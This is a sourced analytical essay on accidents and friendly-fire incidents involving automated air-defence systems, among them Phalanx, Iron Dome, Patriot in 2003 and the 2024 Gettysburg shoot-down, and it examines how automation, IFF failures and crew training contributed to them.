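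In October 1989, in an exercise off the coast of Virginia, the US Navy cargo ship USS *El Paso* hit a target drone with its Phalanx gun. According to later accounts, the drone fell towards the sea and the gun engaged it again as if it were still attacking. Rounds struck the bridge of the assault ship *Iwo Jima*, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor. The Navy said at the time that unidentified objects from *El Paso*'s gun had struck the two men. The later accounts fit the gun's firing rule, because a wrecked drone can keep coming towards the ship at a speed within the limits. A gun that follows a falling object also points lower and lower, towards any ship beyond it.

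### Iron Dome and the machine guns

Iron Dome's rule relies on an unguided rocket following a predictable curve once its motor has burned out. Without air resistance, the rocket would land v² sin(2θ)/g away, where v is its speed at burnout, θ its climb angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. A rocket climbing at 45 degrees and 300 m/s would land about 9.2 km away after 43 seconds. The battery fires only if the predicted landing point lies in an area it is defending.

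A 1 per cent error in the measured speed moves the predicted landing point by about 2 per cent of the range, or 180 m in this example, which could put it in a street instead of a field. More radar readings would reduce the error, but the interceptor also needs time to reach the rocket, so the battery has to fire or hold fire based on an estimate.

The rule saved interceptors in May 2021, as it had in 2014. Palestinian armed groups launched 4,070 rockets in ten days, and 610 fell inside Gaza, according to Israeli military figures reported by the defence publisher Janes. Iron Dome can also work without IFF, because friendly aircraft do not normally fly like falling rockets. But its radar and computer still have to distinguish rockets from other things that travel in a curve, such as bullets.

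Late on 25 March 2018, Hamas, the movement that governs Gaza, was holding a live-fire exercise. Iron Dome batteries mistook its machine-gun fire for rockets heading for Zikim, an Israeli community near the border, and launched interceptors. Reports differ on how many. *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing* (Gross) gives the number as about 20, *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction* (Ahronheim, 2018) as 10, and The War Zone's *Watch Iron Dome Accidentally Launch 11 Interceptors At Machine Gun Fire* as 11. Each interceptor cost about $50,000. Sirens sent thousands of people to shelters.

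Brigadier General Tzvika Haimovitch, the head of Israel's air defences, denied any human or technical error. Ahronheim quotes him as saying that the gunfire "acted like a ballistic missile in every way". The air force had deliberately made the system more sensitive because of unrest on the border. The Jewish Press reported that the operators "did not err" when they fired, which suggests that they took part in the decision and saw nothing wrong. The general had a point, since the weapon did what its settings called for, but the firing was still a mistake, caused by the choice of settings.

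The air force had also had a warning in November 2015, when gunfire in Gaza triggered a launch by the Ashkelon battery. Its single interceptor blew up in the air when there was nothing to hit. Ynetnews' *False alarm causes Iron Dome to fire interceptor missile* (2015) attributed the launch to recent upgrades that had made the system highly sensitive. The army blamed "incorrect identification" for another launch, described in The Jerusalem Post's *Rocket alert sirens sound near Gaza border*, and The Times of Israel's *IDF opens probe after rocket alarms 'unnecessarily' sound in Sderot, border towns* describes interceptors fired at an apparently misidentified drone. Haimovitch said that the tension between sensitivity and false alarms was "constant". Israel seems to have accepted wasting an occasional interceptor to miss fewer rockets.

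### When the machinery itself fails

On 12 October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at the army's training centre at Lohatla. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon, was one of eight standing 20 m apart in a line. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reported that technicians had just finished repairing it and that the burst lasted an eighth of a second. A person takes longer than that to react to a sound, so even an alert supervisor with a finger on the stop button could not have interrupted the burst.

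Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported that an army board of inquiry and a police investigation both blamed a mechanical fault and ruled out software and human negligence. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008), a report of a briefing by the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, traces the fault to the connection between the gun's turning mechanism and a lever for choosing hand or motor drive. The case for a mechanical cause rests largely on official summaries. An opposition party was still pressing a later minister to publish the finished report (Politicsweb, *Release Lohatlha Report*).

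If the inquiry was right, the gun did not misidentify the soldiers as a target, so better rules for selecting targets would not have saved them. The relevant safeguards are careful maintenance and a physical block on where the barrels can point. In a smaller accident of this kind, at Pearl Harbor in 1994, the cruiser *Lake Erie*'s Phalanx fired two rounds during a routine test of its firing circuit. A Navy investigation found that the crew had not properly inspected the gun for leftover ammunition. Nobody reported any injuries.

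### USS Stark

Failing to switch a Phalanx to a firing mode can do greater harm, as it did on 17 May 1987, when an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at *Stark*, apparently by mistake, killing 37 sailors. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released under the Freedom of Information Act, reconstructed the attack minute by minute.

| Local time | What happened |
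|---|---|
| 20:50 | The Phalanx operator leaves for the toilet without telling the officer in charge of the control room |
| 21:03 | A radar operator asks to warn the jet, 43 nautical miles away, and the officer tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | The jet turns towards *Stark* at 32.5 nautical miles, and nobody in the control room notices |
| 21:07 | The jet fires its first missile, and the officer notices the turn |
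| 21:08 | The jet fires its second missile, and *Stark* sends its first radio warning |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart |

The gun stayed in stand-by throughout. The crew had authority to fire, because their rules of engagement included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." In the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, the captain, Glenn Brindel, said he normally kept the gun in manual mode because in automatic it might fire at harmless low-flying aircraft. He also said the crew were switching it to automatic when the first missile hit. Sharp's finding that it never left stand-by contradicts this, and deserves more weight because it draws on formal testimony and exhibits.

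Brindel's caution was reasonable for most of the patrol. Iraqi jets had flown 330 missions against shipping in nine months and passed over American warships every day, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*. But that caution did not justify leaving the gun off once a jet armed with missiles had turned towards the ship. The Naval Institute argues that the officer in charge should then have switched the gun to automatic, aimed a fire-control radar at the jet and turned the ship. He would have had about four minutes. Three days earlier, the destroyer *Coontz* had responded to a similar approach by asking the pilot to identify himself, turning broadside and readying a missile, without firing.

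Switching on the gun might not have been enough to stop the missiles. They came from 30 degrees to the left of the bow, near the edge of the arc the gun could cover. The gun had intermittently failed a test because of a badly connected wire, and its calibration firing was overdue. The crew had not fired it since 22 March, partly because they wrongly believed they could do so only in approved gunnery areas. But the Naval Institute found no evidence that the gun was out of action.

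False alarms also contributed to this missed threat. *Stark* had a receiver that could detect an approaching missile's radar, but its operator had turned off the audible warning because it sounded too easily and distracted him. Gross similarly worries that false alarms will lead residents to stop taking Iron Dome's sirens seriously. Making a system more sensitive helps it catch more attacks, but the additional false alarms can lead people to ignore its warnings.

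### Why the damage stayed local

The three mistaken firings at sea killed one person in total. Phalanx opens fire only at short range and in brief bursts. A 100-round burst from the older guns, which fired 3,000 rounds a minute, lasted two seconds. But the rounds can do harm beyond the range at which the gun opens fire, and both ships hit by stray rounds were beyond the intended target. One was a battleship, which was better protected against the four small rounds that hit it than most of the ships around it would have been.

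*El Paso* and *Yugiri* were also taking part in planned exercises far from any enemy, with rescuers close at hand. The forces they hit were friendly and could learn within minutes that the shot was an accident. A Japanese admiral apologised in person to the A-6 pilot's wife that week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Pilot's Wife Gets Japanese Apology*. If the aircraft had belonged to a rival state, that state's government would have had more reason to doubt that the shooting was an accident.

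In the 2018 Iron Dome launch, the interceptors hit nothing, and the army soon announced that there had been no rockets. Yet Ynetnews' *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'* reports that about two hours later an Israeli tank fired at two observation posts in northern Gaza. Gross suggests that the army may have mistakenly believed the exercise fire was aimed at Israel, and quotes its statement that it takes seriously "all types of fire" at Israeli territory. It is unclear whether the tank would have fired if the sirens had never sounded.

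## How Patriot batteries shot down friendly jets in 2003

Phalanx selects targets by their speed and direction, and Iron Dome by where they will land. Patriot's computer first has to classify the object it is tracking, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself. This classification largely determines whether the crew may fire without asking anyone. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets ten days apart, killing three airmen, because their computers had reported missiles that did not exist.

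### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control van, according to the U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter from a field manual. The radar, a flat panel on a trailer, searches the sky, follows targets and guides interceptors. According to a 1987 U.S. Army manual, it did the work of nine radars in other systems. Two people run the engagement from the van. Each battery reports to a battalion, where a tactical director and an assistant oversee all the batteries from their own van.

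When the radar picks up an object, the computer starts a track and compares the object's flight with stored criteria for each type of threat. For a ballistic missile, it also predicts the point of impact, and the crew can hold fire if nothing there needs defending. Patriot crews let six Iraqi missiles pass in 2003 for this reason, according to a US spokeswoman quoted in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

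The battery also sends an IFF query, and the computer marks the track as friendly, hostile or unknown. One criterion for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile is that it does not reply, so a friendly jet with a broken transponder meets that criterion.

The crew see each track as a symbol on a screen, which shows how the computer has classified the object but not what it looks like. They can call up more data, such as its speed and height, and ask the battalion for any other information about it.

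Patriot's identification and engagement settings can each be automatic. A battery can therefore require an operator's order for every shot while the computer alone identifies each track. Unless the operator checks the data, the order to fire is then based on an identification that no person has examined.

The computer sends the launch command by cable or radio, either when someone gives the order or on its own in automatic mode. The radar guides the interceptor towards the target, and a seeker in the interceptor's nose helps it find the target at the end of its flight. The older PAC-2 interceptor explodes close to the target, while the PAC-3 destroys the target by hitting it. An operator can still abort the shot while the interceptor is in the air.

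### Where the automatic mode came from

An engineer at Patriot's manufacturer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft would have been at risk there, and wasting an interceptor would have mattered far less than letting a warhead through. Patriot works much lower down, among friendly jets and airliners, where misidentifying an aircraft is more likely and more harmful.

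Hawley calls Patriot's logic "brittle", meaning that it handles typical cases but not unusual or ambiguous ones. Once an automatic engagement begins, operators can do little to influence it except stop it. Hawley's early studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and when Patriot first entered service, the Army's guidance told crews not to use it.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles came too fast for the semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none was hit, and the Army was very pleased with Patriot. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that relying on the automatic mode would lead to trouble. He says he "got nowhere" with the people who designed the system and its training.

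### Why a battery may defend itself

The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997) gave Patriot the job of stopping every kind of airborne threat. But in 2003, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defence, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It also had a self-defence role against anti-radiation missiles, but no assigned role against aircraft.

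This exception exists because a battery has to transmit to detect anything, and the missile follows those transmissions to the radar, which the battery cannot do without. Switching the radar off may save it, but then nobody is watching for ballistic missiles. The Air Force normally controls when Army Patriots may fire, and a crew with a missile on the way may not have time to ask permission. AP reported that an American F-16 damaged a Patriot radar with one of these missiles on 24 March, after the battery had locked on to the jet.

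However, the exception depended entirely on the computer's label, so a crew with no authority to fire at aircraft could fire at one labelled as an anti-radiation missile.

### The Tornado, 23 March

Shortly before three in the morning, two RAF Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The second jet had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 m) when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

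*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), a summary of the RAF board of inquiry, is the fullest public account. The board had the jet's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from British and American personnel. It found that the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The track met all the criteria, the rules of engagement allowed the crew to defend themselves, and they fired.

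The board judged the criteria too broad. The programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its base met those criteria. Criteria based on the weapons Iraq was known to have would have been much tighter. The board also faulted the rules of engagement, which had no safeguard for a mislabelled friendly aircraft.

Both the Patriot battery and the Tornado had trouble with IFF. The Tornado should have answered in Mode 4, an encrypted code, and ground crew had confirmed before engine start that the equipment worked. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the jet had answered any query during the mission. It thought a power failure was the most likely explanation, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew could have followed the procedure for flying with a broken IFF only if they had known theirs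 was broken.

The battery could also have used Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. Loading them would have mattered only if the jet could still answer in Mode 1, and a power failure might have disabled that as well.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a wider view of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. The board calls the battery's isolation "autonomous operation", which here means working apart from headquarters and does not refer to the weapon's mode. The summary does not give the mode, although it describes the crew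 as deciding to fire.

The board also listed the route, because the people who planned the jets' return had not considered the Patriots' positions and range.

US Central Command's investigators blamed the jet's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot and that the crew had obeyed their rules. But Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented its findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

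If the transponder caused the accident, the RAF needs to fix its transponders, but if the criteria and the rules did, every jet that failed to answer was in danger. The British explanation is more convincing, because a defence that relies on every transponder working will eventually encounter a jet whose transponder has failed.

Sources also disagree about how long the crew had. The British board put it at about one minute, and thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have relabelled the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's work on fitting equipment to its users, puts the decision at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the symbol first appeared and when the crew had to commit, but neither source states this. The crew could perhaps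 have queried the neighbouring battery in a minute, but in ten seconds they could hardly have done more than accept or reject the label.

### The F/A-18, 2 April

Because of the Tornado's loss, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before each shot.

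UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew F/A-18s from the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, wrote in his last email home that avoiding American Patriots was among his main concerns. On 2 April he was flying one of two F/A-18s returning from a bombing mission over Baghdad. The jets flew south near Karbala, where a Patriot battalion had moved up to protect advancing US troops from missiles that might carry chemical weapons.

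According to a reconstruction by CNA (2018), a research centre that works for the US Navy, a US E-3 early-warning aircraft was tracking both jets and reporting them as friendly. The Patriots were also tracking them, but as unknown, and nobody matched the two sets of tracks. The Patriot system then classified the lead jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area it was defending. The operator ordered the firing units into operating mode without examining the track, and a few seconds later the system launched by itself, killing White.

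According to Hawley, the battalion's tactical director intended "Bring your launchers to ready" only as an instruction to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer already had a track that met its conditions for firing. Only the standby setting was preventing a launch, so removing it had the same effect as ordering a shot. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

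The safeguard introduced after the Tornado shoot-down therefore required a person to decide whether the launchers should be ready, when someone needed to decide whether the track was really a missile. Semi-automatic mode would have given the operator that decision, but it had proved too slow for ballistic missiles in 1991.

Central Command gave a different account in a summary reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to the summary, one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake, and seconds later another battery did too. Each report made the others look more reliable, and operators grew "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. But CNA, like Hawley, says the system launched automatically after a change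 of setting. Central Command may have treated the order to get ready as an order to launch because that was its effect.

Either way, the two batteries' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they had the same type of radar and similar software, so whatever misled one could easily mislead the other. The E-3 used a different radar and got the right answer.

Accounts also differ on what the radar detected. In 2007 Hawley wrote, as did CNA and Central Command, that the system had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In 2017 he wrote that the missile track was false and that investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference. In this account, there was no object where the computer had placed the missile. A PAC-3 flew to the spot, switched on its seeker and found the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby.

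If the later version is right, even perfect IFF might not have saved White, because the false track had no aircraft behind it to send a reply. Better rules for telling jets from missiles would not have helped either. The useful safeguards would have been checks on whether the track was real and which friendly aircraft were close to the interceptor's path. The E-3's data could have helped with the second check. Hawley spoke with the officer who led the Army's inquiry, which counts in favour of his later version, but no public document settles the matter. The Defense Science Board, which had access to classified briefings, concluded that there was often too little data to tell exactly what had failed in these incidents.

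NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that the investigation found soldiers had broken standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army had trained them to do. In the end, Central Command disciplined nobody.

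### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board looked at both shoot-downs together. It considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because the batteries destroyed or probably destroyed all nine ballistic missiles they engaged, but it also found three weaknesses.

One problem was Mode 4 IFF (identification friend or foe), which "performed very poorly". The board noted that training exercises had exposed this many times, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. With 41,000 coalition flights passing dozens of batteries, even rare failures were likely to kill someone.

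Another problem was that the services did not share one picture of the air. Commanders tended to assume that Patriot batteries, E-3s and Aegis ships routinely exchanged and matched their tracks, but the necessary links did not exist, so a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone".

The board also criticised the Army for operating Patriot largely automatically and training operators to trust the software. This approach would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Patriots faced a few missiles among a great many friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control over what the battery did.

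| Account | Cause of the Tornado's loss | Cause of the F/A-18's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Central Command, as reported by American Forces Press Service and The Washington Post | A failed transponder | Two batteries and a command centre made and reinforced the same error |
| RAF board, in the Ministry of Defence summary | Eight factors, including broad criteria, weak firing rules, training, isolation and IFF | Not covered |
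| CNA | Not covered | Nobody matched the tracks, and the operator did not check before changing the setting |
| Defense Science Board | Poor IFF, no shared air picture, too much automation | The same |
| Hawley | Misplaced trust and poor training | The same, plus a false track and a misunderstood order |

Most of these explanations can be true at once. A working transponder would probably have saved the Tornado, and tighter criteria, a link to headquarters or a more sceptical crew might have saved it too.

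### Hawley's argument about automation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander of Fort Bliss, where the Army trained its air defenders, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay alert. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. Vane wanted an explanation of how the Army had got into a position where such accidents were almost inevitable, not another reconstruction of the two nights.

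In Hawley's account, the Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, but nobody worked out what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. The operator's job changed from controlling engagements to supervising a machine that controlled them. Because this happened gradually, over about 25 years of upgrades, the Army went on choosing, training and testing crews as if they still had the old job.

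Supervising a machine is hard, partly because people are bad at watching a screen for hours while nothing happens. When something does happen, they have to work out what the machine is doing and why before they can judge whether it is wrong. A person who has been making the decisions all along already knows most of this. A supervisor needs to understand the machine better than an ordinary operator does, so more automation can require more training, although the Army had assumed it would require less.

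Operational tests had also repeatedly shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army did not include this in the crews' training or procedures. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system "without question". The Army's inquiry found that training consisted of "rote drills", with little exercise of judgement. Crews learned to run an engagement much as they learned to pack up and move the equipment. Personnel practices also put inexperienced people in key positions. The inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

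Hawley concludes from this that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever its mode. The crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, did decide to fire, but they had no independent information and had learned not to doubt the computer, so their decision added very little protection against its errors.

The British board's summary supports much of this. It describes the Patriot crew as "fully trained" but says their training had concentrated on generic threats and neglected false alarms. The two accounts describe the same gap in different words, since a crew can pass every Army test without learning to recognise when the computer is wrong.

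However, Hawley's team studied two accidents after the fact and had no comparison group of better-trained crews, so the work shows a plausible chain of causes but doesn't measure how much training would have helped. Hawley had been predicting such accidents since 1992 and was likely to see these as confirmation. He concedes that specialists like him are good at predicting which kinds of error will occur but poor at predicting when or how often. Even a sceptical crew would have needed other information to check the system against, and the isolated battery in Kuwait mostly lacked it.

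Better evidence came from 2006, when the Army tested new Patriot software meant to fix the problems of 2003. Soldiers completed their training events but did not reach the required level of performance. During the test they still shot down simulated friendly aircraft, or came close to doing so, "all-too-frequently". Hawley admits that the poor training makes it hard to judge the new software, but the test does show that changing the software was not enough. Army evaluators found that the new version required more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for, but the request to release it largely ignored these problems.

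Hawley wants to keep the automatic mode, which he considers necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, and he warns that crews who distrust the machine too much can also fail. He wants crews to learn from experience when to trust the system, through difficult cases in training and more time in the job. He also criticises his own profession. For two decades the Army's human-factors specialists had concentrated on displays and controls, relied heavily on questionnaires, and let others dismiss serious problems as something that training would fix later.

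### What changed, and whether it lasted

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 was lost, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This removed the exception that had led to the Tornado's loss, but it also left too little time to stop many ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, it effectively "took Patriot out of the fight". Iraq fired no more missiles that the batteries needed to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done.

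The RAF's commander asked for an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning that would cover every kind of IFF failure. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed satellite radios to connect battalion headquarters with the higher command that identifies targets and approves shots. It also listed software that was better at classifying objects and matching tracks. The radios and software address the isolation of the Tornado's battery and the unmatched tracks in the F/A-18 case. The Army also tested a larger command post, modelled on the control room of an Aegis cruiser, so that firing decisions would not be left to two people in a van.

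The Army said in its statement that operators already received "extensive training in a highly realistic, joint service environment". Hawley's account of the test two years later is hard to reconcile with that.

By 2017 he saw some progress. The Army had accepted that the system could be wrong and had increased oversight of firing decisions. Training included incidents like those of 2003 and taught soldiers to question the computer's labels. But training was not much longer, and people still left their crews before they became fully proficient. In tests, crews still made the same kinds of mistake, especially when events departed from the script. The Air Force still had to approve every Patriot shot.

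Hawley's 2017 paper appears to be the latest detailed public account of how well the reforms held, and later evidence is indirect. Patriot still has its automatic mode. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation listed Patriot among the weapons that can engage targets without a person triggering each shot.

In June 2025 two Patriot batteries defended Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that about 44 soldiers had stayed to do it and that the oldest was a 28-year-old captain, according to The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History*. A crew that young cannot have had the long experience that Hawley recommends, so the personnel system seems to have changed little. The soldiers did a dangerous job under heavy attack. But automatic mode works best in those conditions, with missiles coming in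 and many of the base's aircraft already gone, so their success is little evidence of whether such a crew would spot a mislabelled friendly jet.

On 1 March 2026, US time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during fighting with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. The War Zone, however, cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible, and says that damage to one of the aircraft fits this explanation. If so, the incident was not a repeat of 2003 and is not evidence against Patriot, although the attack did combine aircraft and missiles, as the Defense Science Board had expected in future wars. It is unclear whether US batteries in the region still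 needed the Air Force's approval to defend themselves.

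## How warships tell friend from threat, and the 2024 Gettysburg shoot-down

On 22 December 2024 the US cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook an American F/A-18 for a Houthi cruise missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. The jet was returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*, which *Gettysburg* was there to protect. The cruiser carried Aegis, and its captain decided to fire. Fortune (2024) described the mistake as puzzling that day, because the ships in a battle group share radar data and talk to each other by radio. Those links turned out to be in poor condition, which the people relying on them did not know.

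### How Aegis builds its picture of the air

The Aegis radar watches in all directions and automatically starts a track on each object it detects. According to *Fire Control Systems*, a US Navy training text, two sets of computers then use the tracks, one for command and decision and the other for weapons control. The first works out what each object is and whether it matters, and the second matches targets to missiles.

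Radar measures where an object is and how it moves, but not whose it is. The ship has to get that from other sources, mainly these:

- **IFF.** Mode 5, a newer encrypted code, has replaced the Mode 4 that served the Patriots so badly in 2003. The ship's software must attach each reply to the right track. If it fails to, the aircraft has answered but the operator sees no answer.
- **Link 16.** Ships and aircraft exchange tracks over this encrypted radio network. Each aircraft also regularly broadcasts its own position and identity, so a friendly jet can show up as friendly without anyone asking.
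- **Sensor sharing.** A separate network, Cooperative Engagement Capability, passes on the radar measurements themselves, so that several ships and aircraft can build one track together. Over Link 16 they exchange finished tracks, and two ships may hold different labels for the same aircraft.
- **People.** The crew should know which aircraft are flying and when they are due back. They can also call the pilot, the carrier or the crew of an early-warning aircraft overhead.

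If one of these sources fails, another may still identify a friendly aircraft. A jet with a dead transponder may still appear on Link 16, and one with no working radio equipment may still be on the flight schedule. A missile appears in none of these sources, so a contact's absence from all of them is part of the crew's evidence that it is a missile.

### Rules the crew writes in advance

Aegis crews tell the system how to react by entering rules called doctrine statements. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a US Naval War College paper, describes them as "if-then" statements about a track. The conditions can concern the track's position, height, course, speed, identity and IFF response, how close it will pass, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. An invented example is a statement covering any object in the air that is within 20 miles, below 200 feet, faster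 than 450 knots, heading for the ship and not answering IFF. The resulting action could be an alert, a recommendation or a missile launch.

Before a deployment, the crew collects data on the weapons they are likely to meet and writes statements to fit. They should revise the statements when the ship moves to another region. This is an advantage over the Patriot in 2003, whose criteria for anti-radiation missiles were based on weapons from all over the world. But several statements may apply to the same track, and Montgomery reports that operators did not fully understand how the statements interacted.

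Careful drafting cannot rescue a condition such as "not answering IFF" if the ship's own software loses a friendly jet's reply.

### From semi-automatic to automatic

*In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009) lists four Aegis modes. In "semi-automatic", people work with the system to judge when and at what to shoot. In "automatic special", people set priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer decides how to apply them. In "automatic", operators receive the data but the system works without them. In "casualty", the system does whatever it calculates is best to keep the ship from being hit. People can override the system in any mode. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) adds that a crew can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the area.

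Aegis is normally less independent than this list suggests. Montgomery, a Navy commander, reports that the Navy deliberately requires a human decision before launch. Crews write this requirement into the doctrine statements, and a switch with a physical key can disable the missile launchers. Operators she interviewed gave two reasons. They regarded the decision to kill as the captain's own, and they did not trust the system enough to let it fire unsupervised, partly because rough weather and nearby coasts can make a radar report objects that do not exist or miss real ones.

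SIPRI's finding that crews reserve the fully automatic setting for cruise missiles is consistent with this, since the setting is an exception they can turn on. Montgomery thinks the Navy uses it too little. Her paper opens with a fictional attack on a destroyer near a Chinese-held reef. The ship's launch key is turned off, and supersonic missiles hit it before anyone can react. She is right that supersonic missiles leave hardly any time for an order. But a captain who leaves the launch decision to the computer relies on whatever information the computer has about the track's identity, and *Gettysburg*'s equipment was giving its crew very little reliable information.

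### The night of 21–22 December

The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, with much of it blacked out. Times below are in universal time (Zulu), so the shots are dated late on 21 December, though it was early on 22 December aboard the ships.

*Gettysburg* was the strike group's air-defence command, but it had operated with the group for only seven of the 45 days before the incident, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It had returned to the Red Sea just days before the shoot-down, and its crew took no part in planning that day's air strikes on Yemen. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing, but the briefing was never fully approved and did not reach every unit involved.

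Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike aircraft took off at about 17:00 and that Link 16 was down from about 18:00 until just after 21:00. The Houthis responded to the strikes sooner than the Americans expected, with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, and the carrier strike group reassigned some strike jets to air defence. The aircraft in the air were therefore no longer following the original plan. The reassignment surprised *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object.

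As the jets returned, some radio messages went unanswered. *Gettysburg*'s watch team came to believe every friendly aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18F Super Hornets were still approaching, and the system showed them as "unknown". The team then mistook them for cruise missiles. It is unclear whether software or a sailor first applied that label.

At 23:25 *Gettysburg* fired an SM-2, a long-range anti-aircraft missile, at the first jet, which had been refuelling other aircraft. The jet's two crew members watched the launch and assumed the target was a drone. The missile reached the top of its climb and turned towards them, and they ejected just before it hit. Rescuers later recovered them. About a minute after the first launch, the ship fired at the second jet, which had taken fuel from the first shortly before. Its crew also considered ejecting, but the pilot accelerated and the missile passed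 one or two plane-lengths behind. *Gettysburg* also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire.

The whole engagement took little more than a minute. Someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," and the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a track that had been labelled a missile. Even so, for almost five minutes the officer in charge of the group's command centre gave no order to hold fire.

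### What had failed

| How the crew might have recognised the jets | Its condition that night |
|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults over several weeks; the watch team did not know |
| Link 16 | Repeated losses in the preceding days and hours |
| *Gettysburg*'s own radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the shots, while a helicopter landed on the ship |
| Early-warning aircraft overhead | Problems with its radar |
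| Knowledge of who was flying | Crew absent from the planning; false belief that all jets had landed |
| Radio | Unanswered messages, conflicting information for pilots, ceasefire calls ignored or unheard |

IFF replies stayed on the screen after they were out of date, Mode 5 replies failed to appear, and replies did not match the tracks that the ships shared. These faults are in how the ship handles replies, so a pilot with a working transponder can do nothing about them.

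The watch team's ignorance of the faults probably did as much harm as the faults themselves. Suppose 900 friendly jets and 100 missiles approach a carrier. If IFF works and only one friendly jet in a hundred fails to answer, nine jets and 100 missiles will be silent, so a silent object is a missile about 92 per cent of the time. If a fault loses half of the friendly replies, 450 jets will be silent, and a silent object is a missile only about 18 per cent of the time. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator who does not know about the fault has good reason to believe a silent object is a missile and does not know to hesitate.

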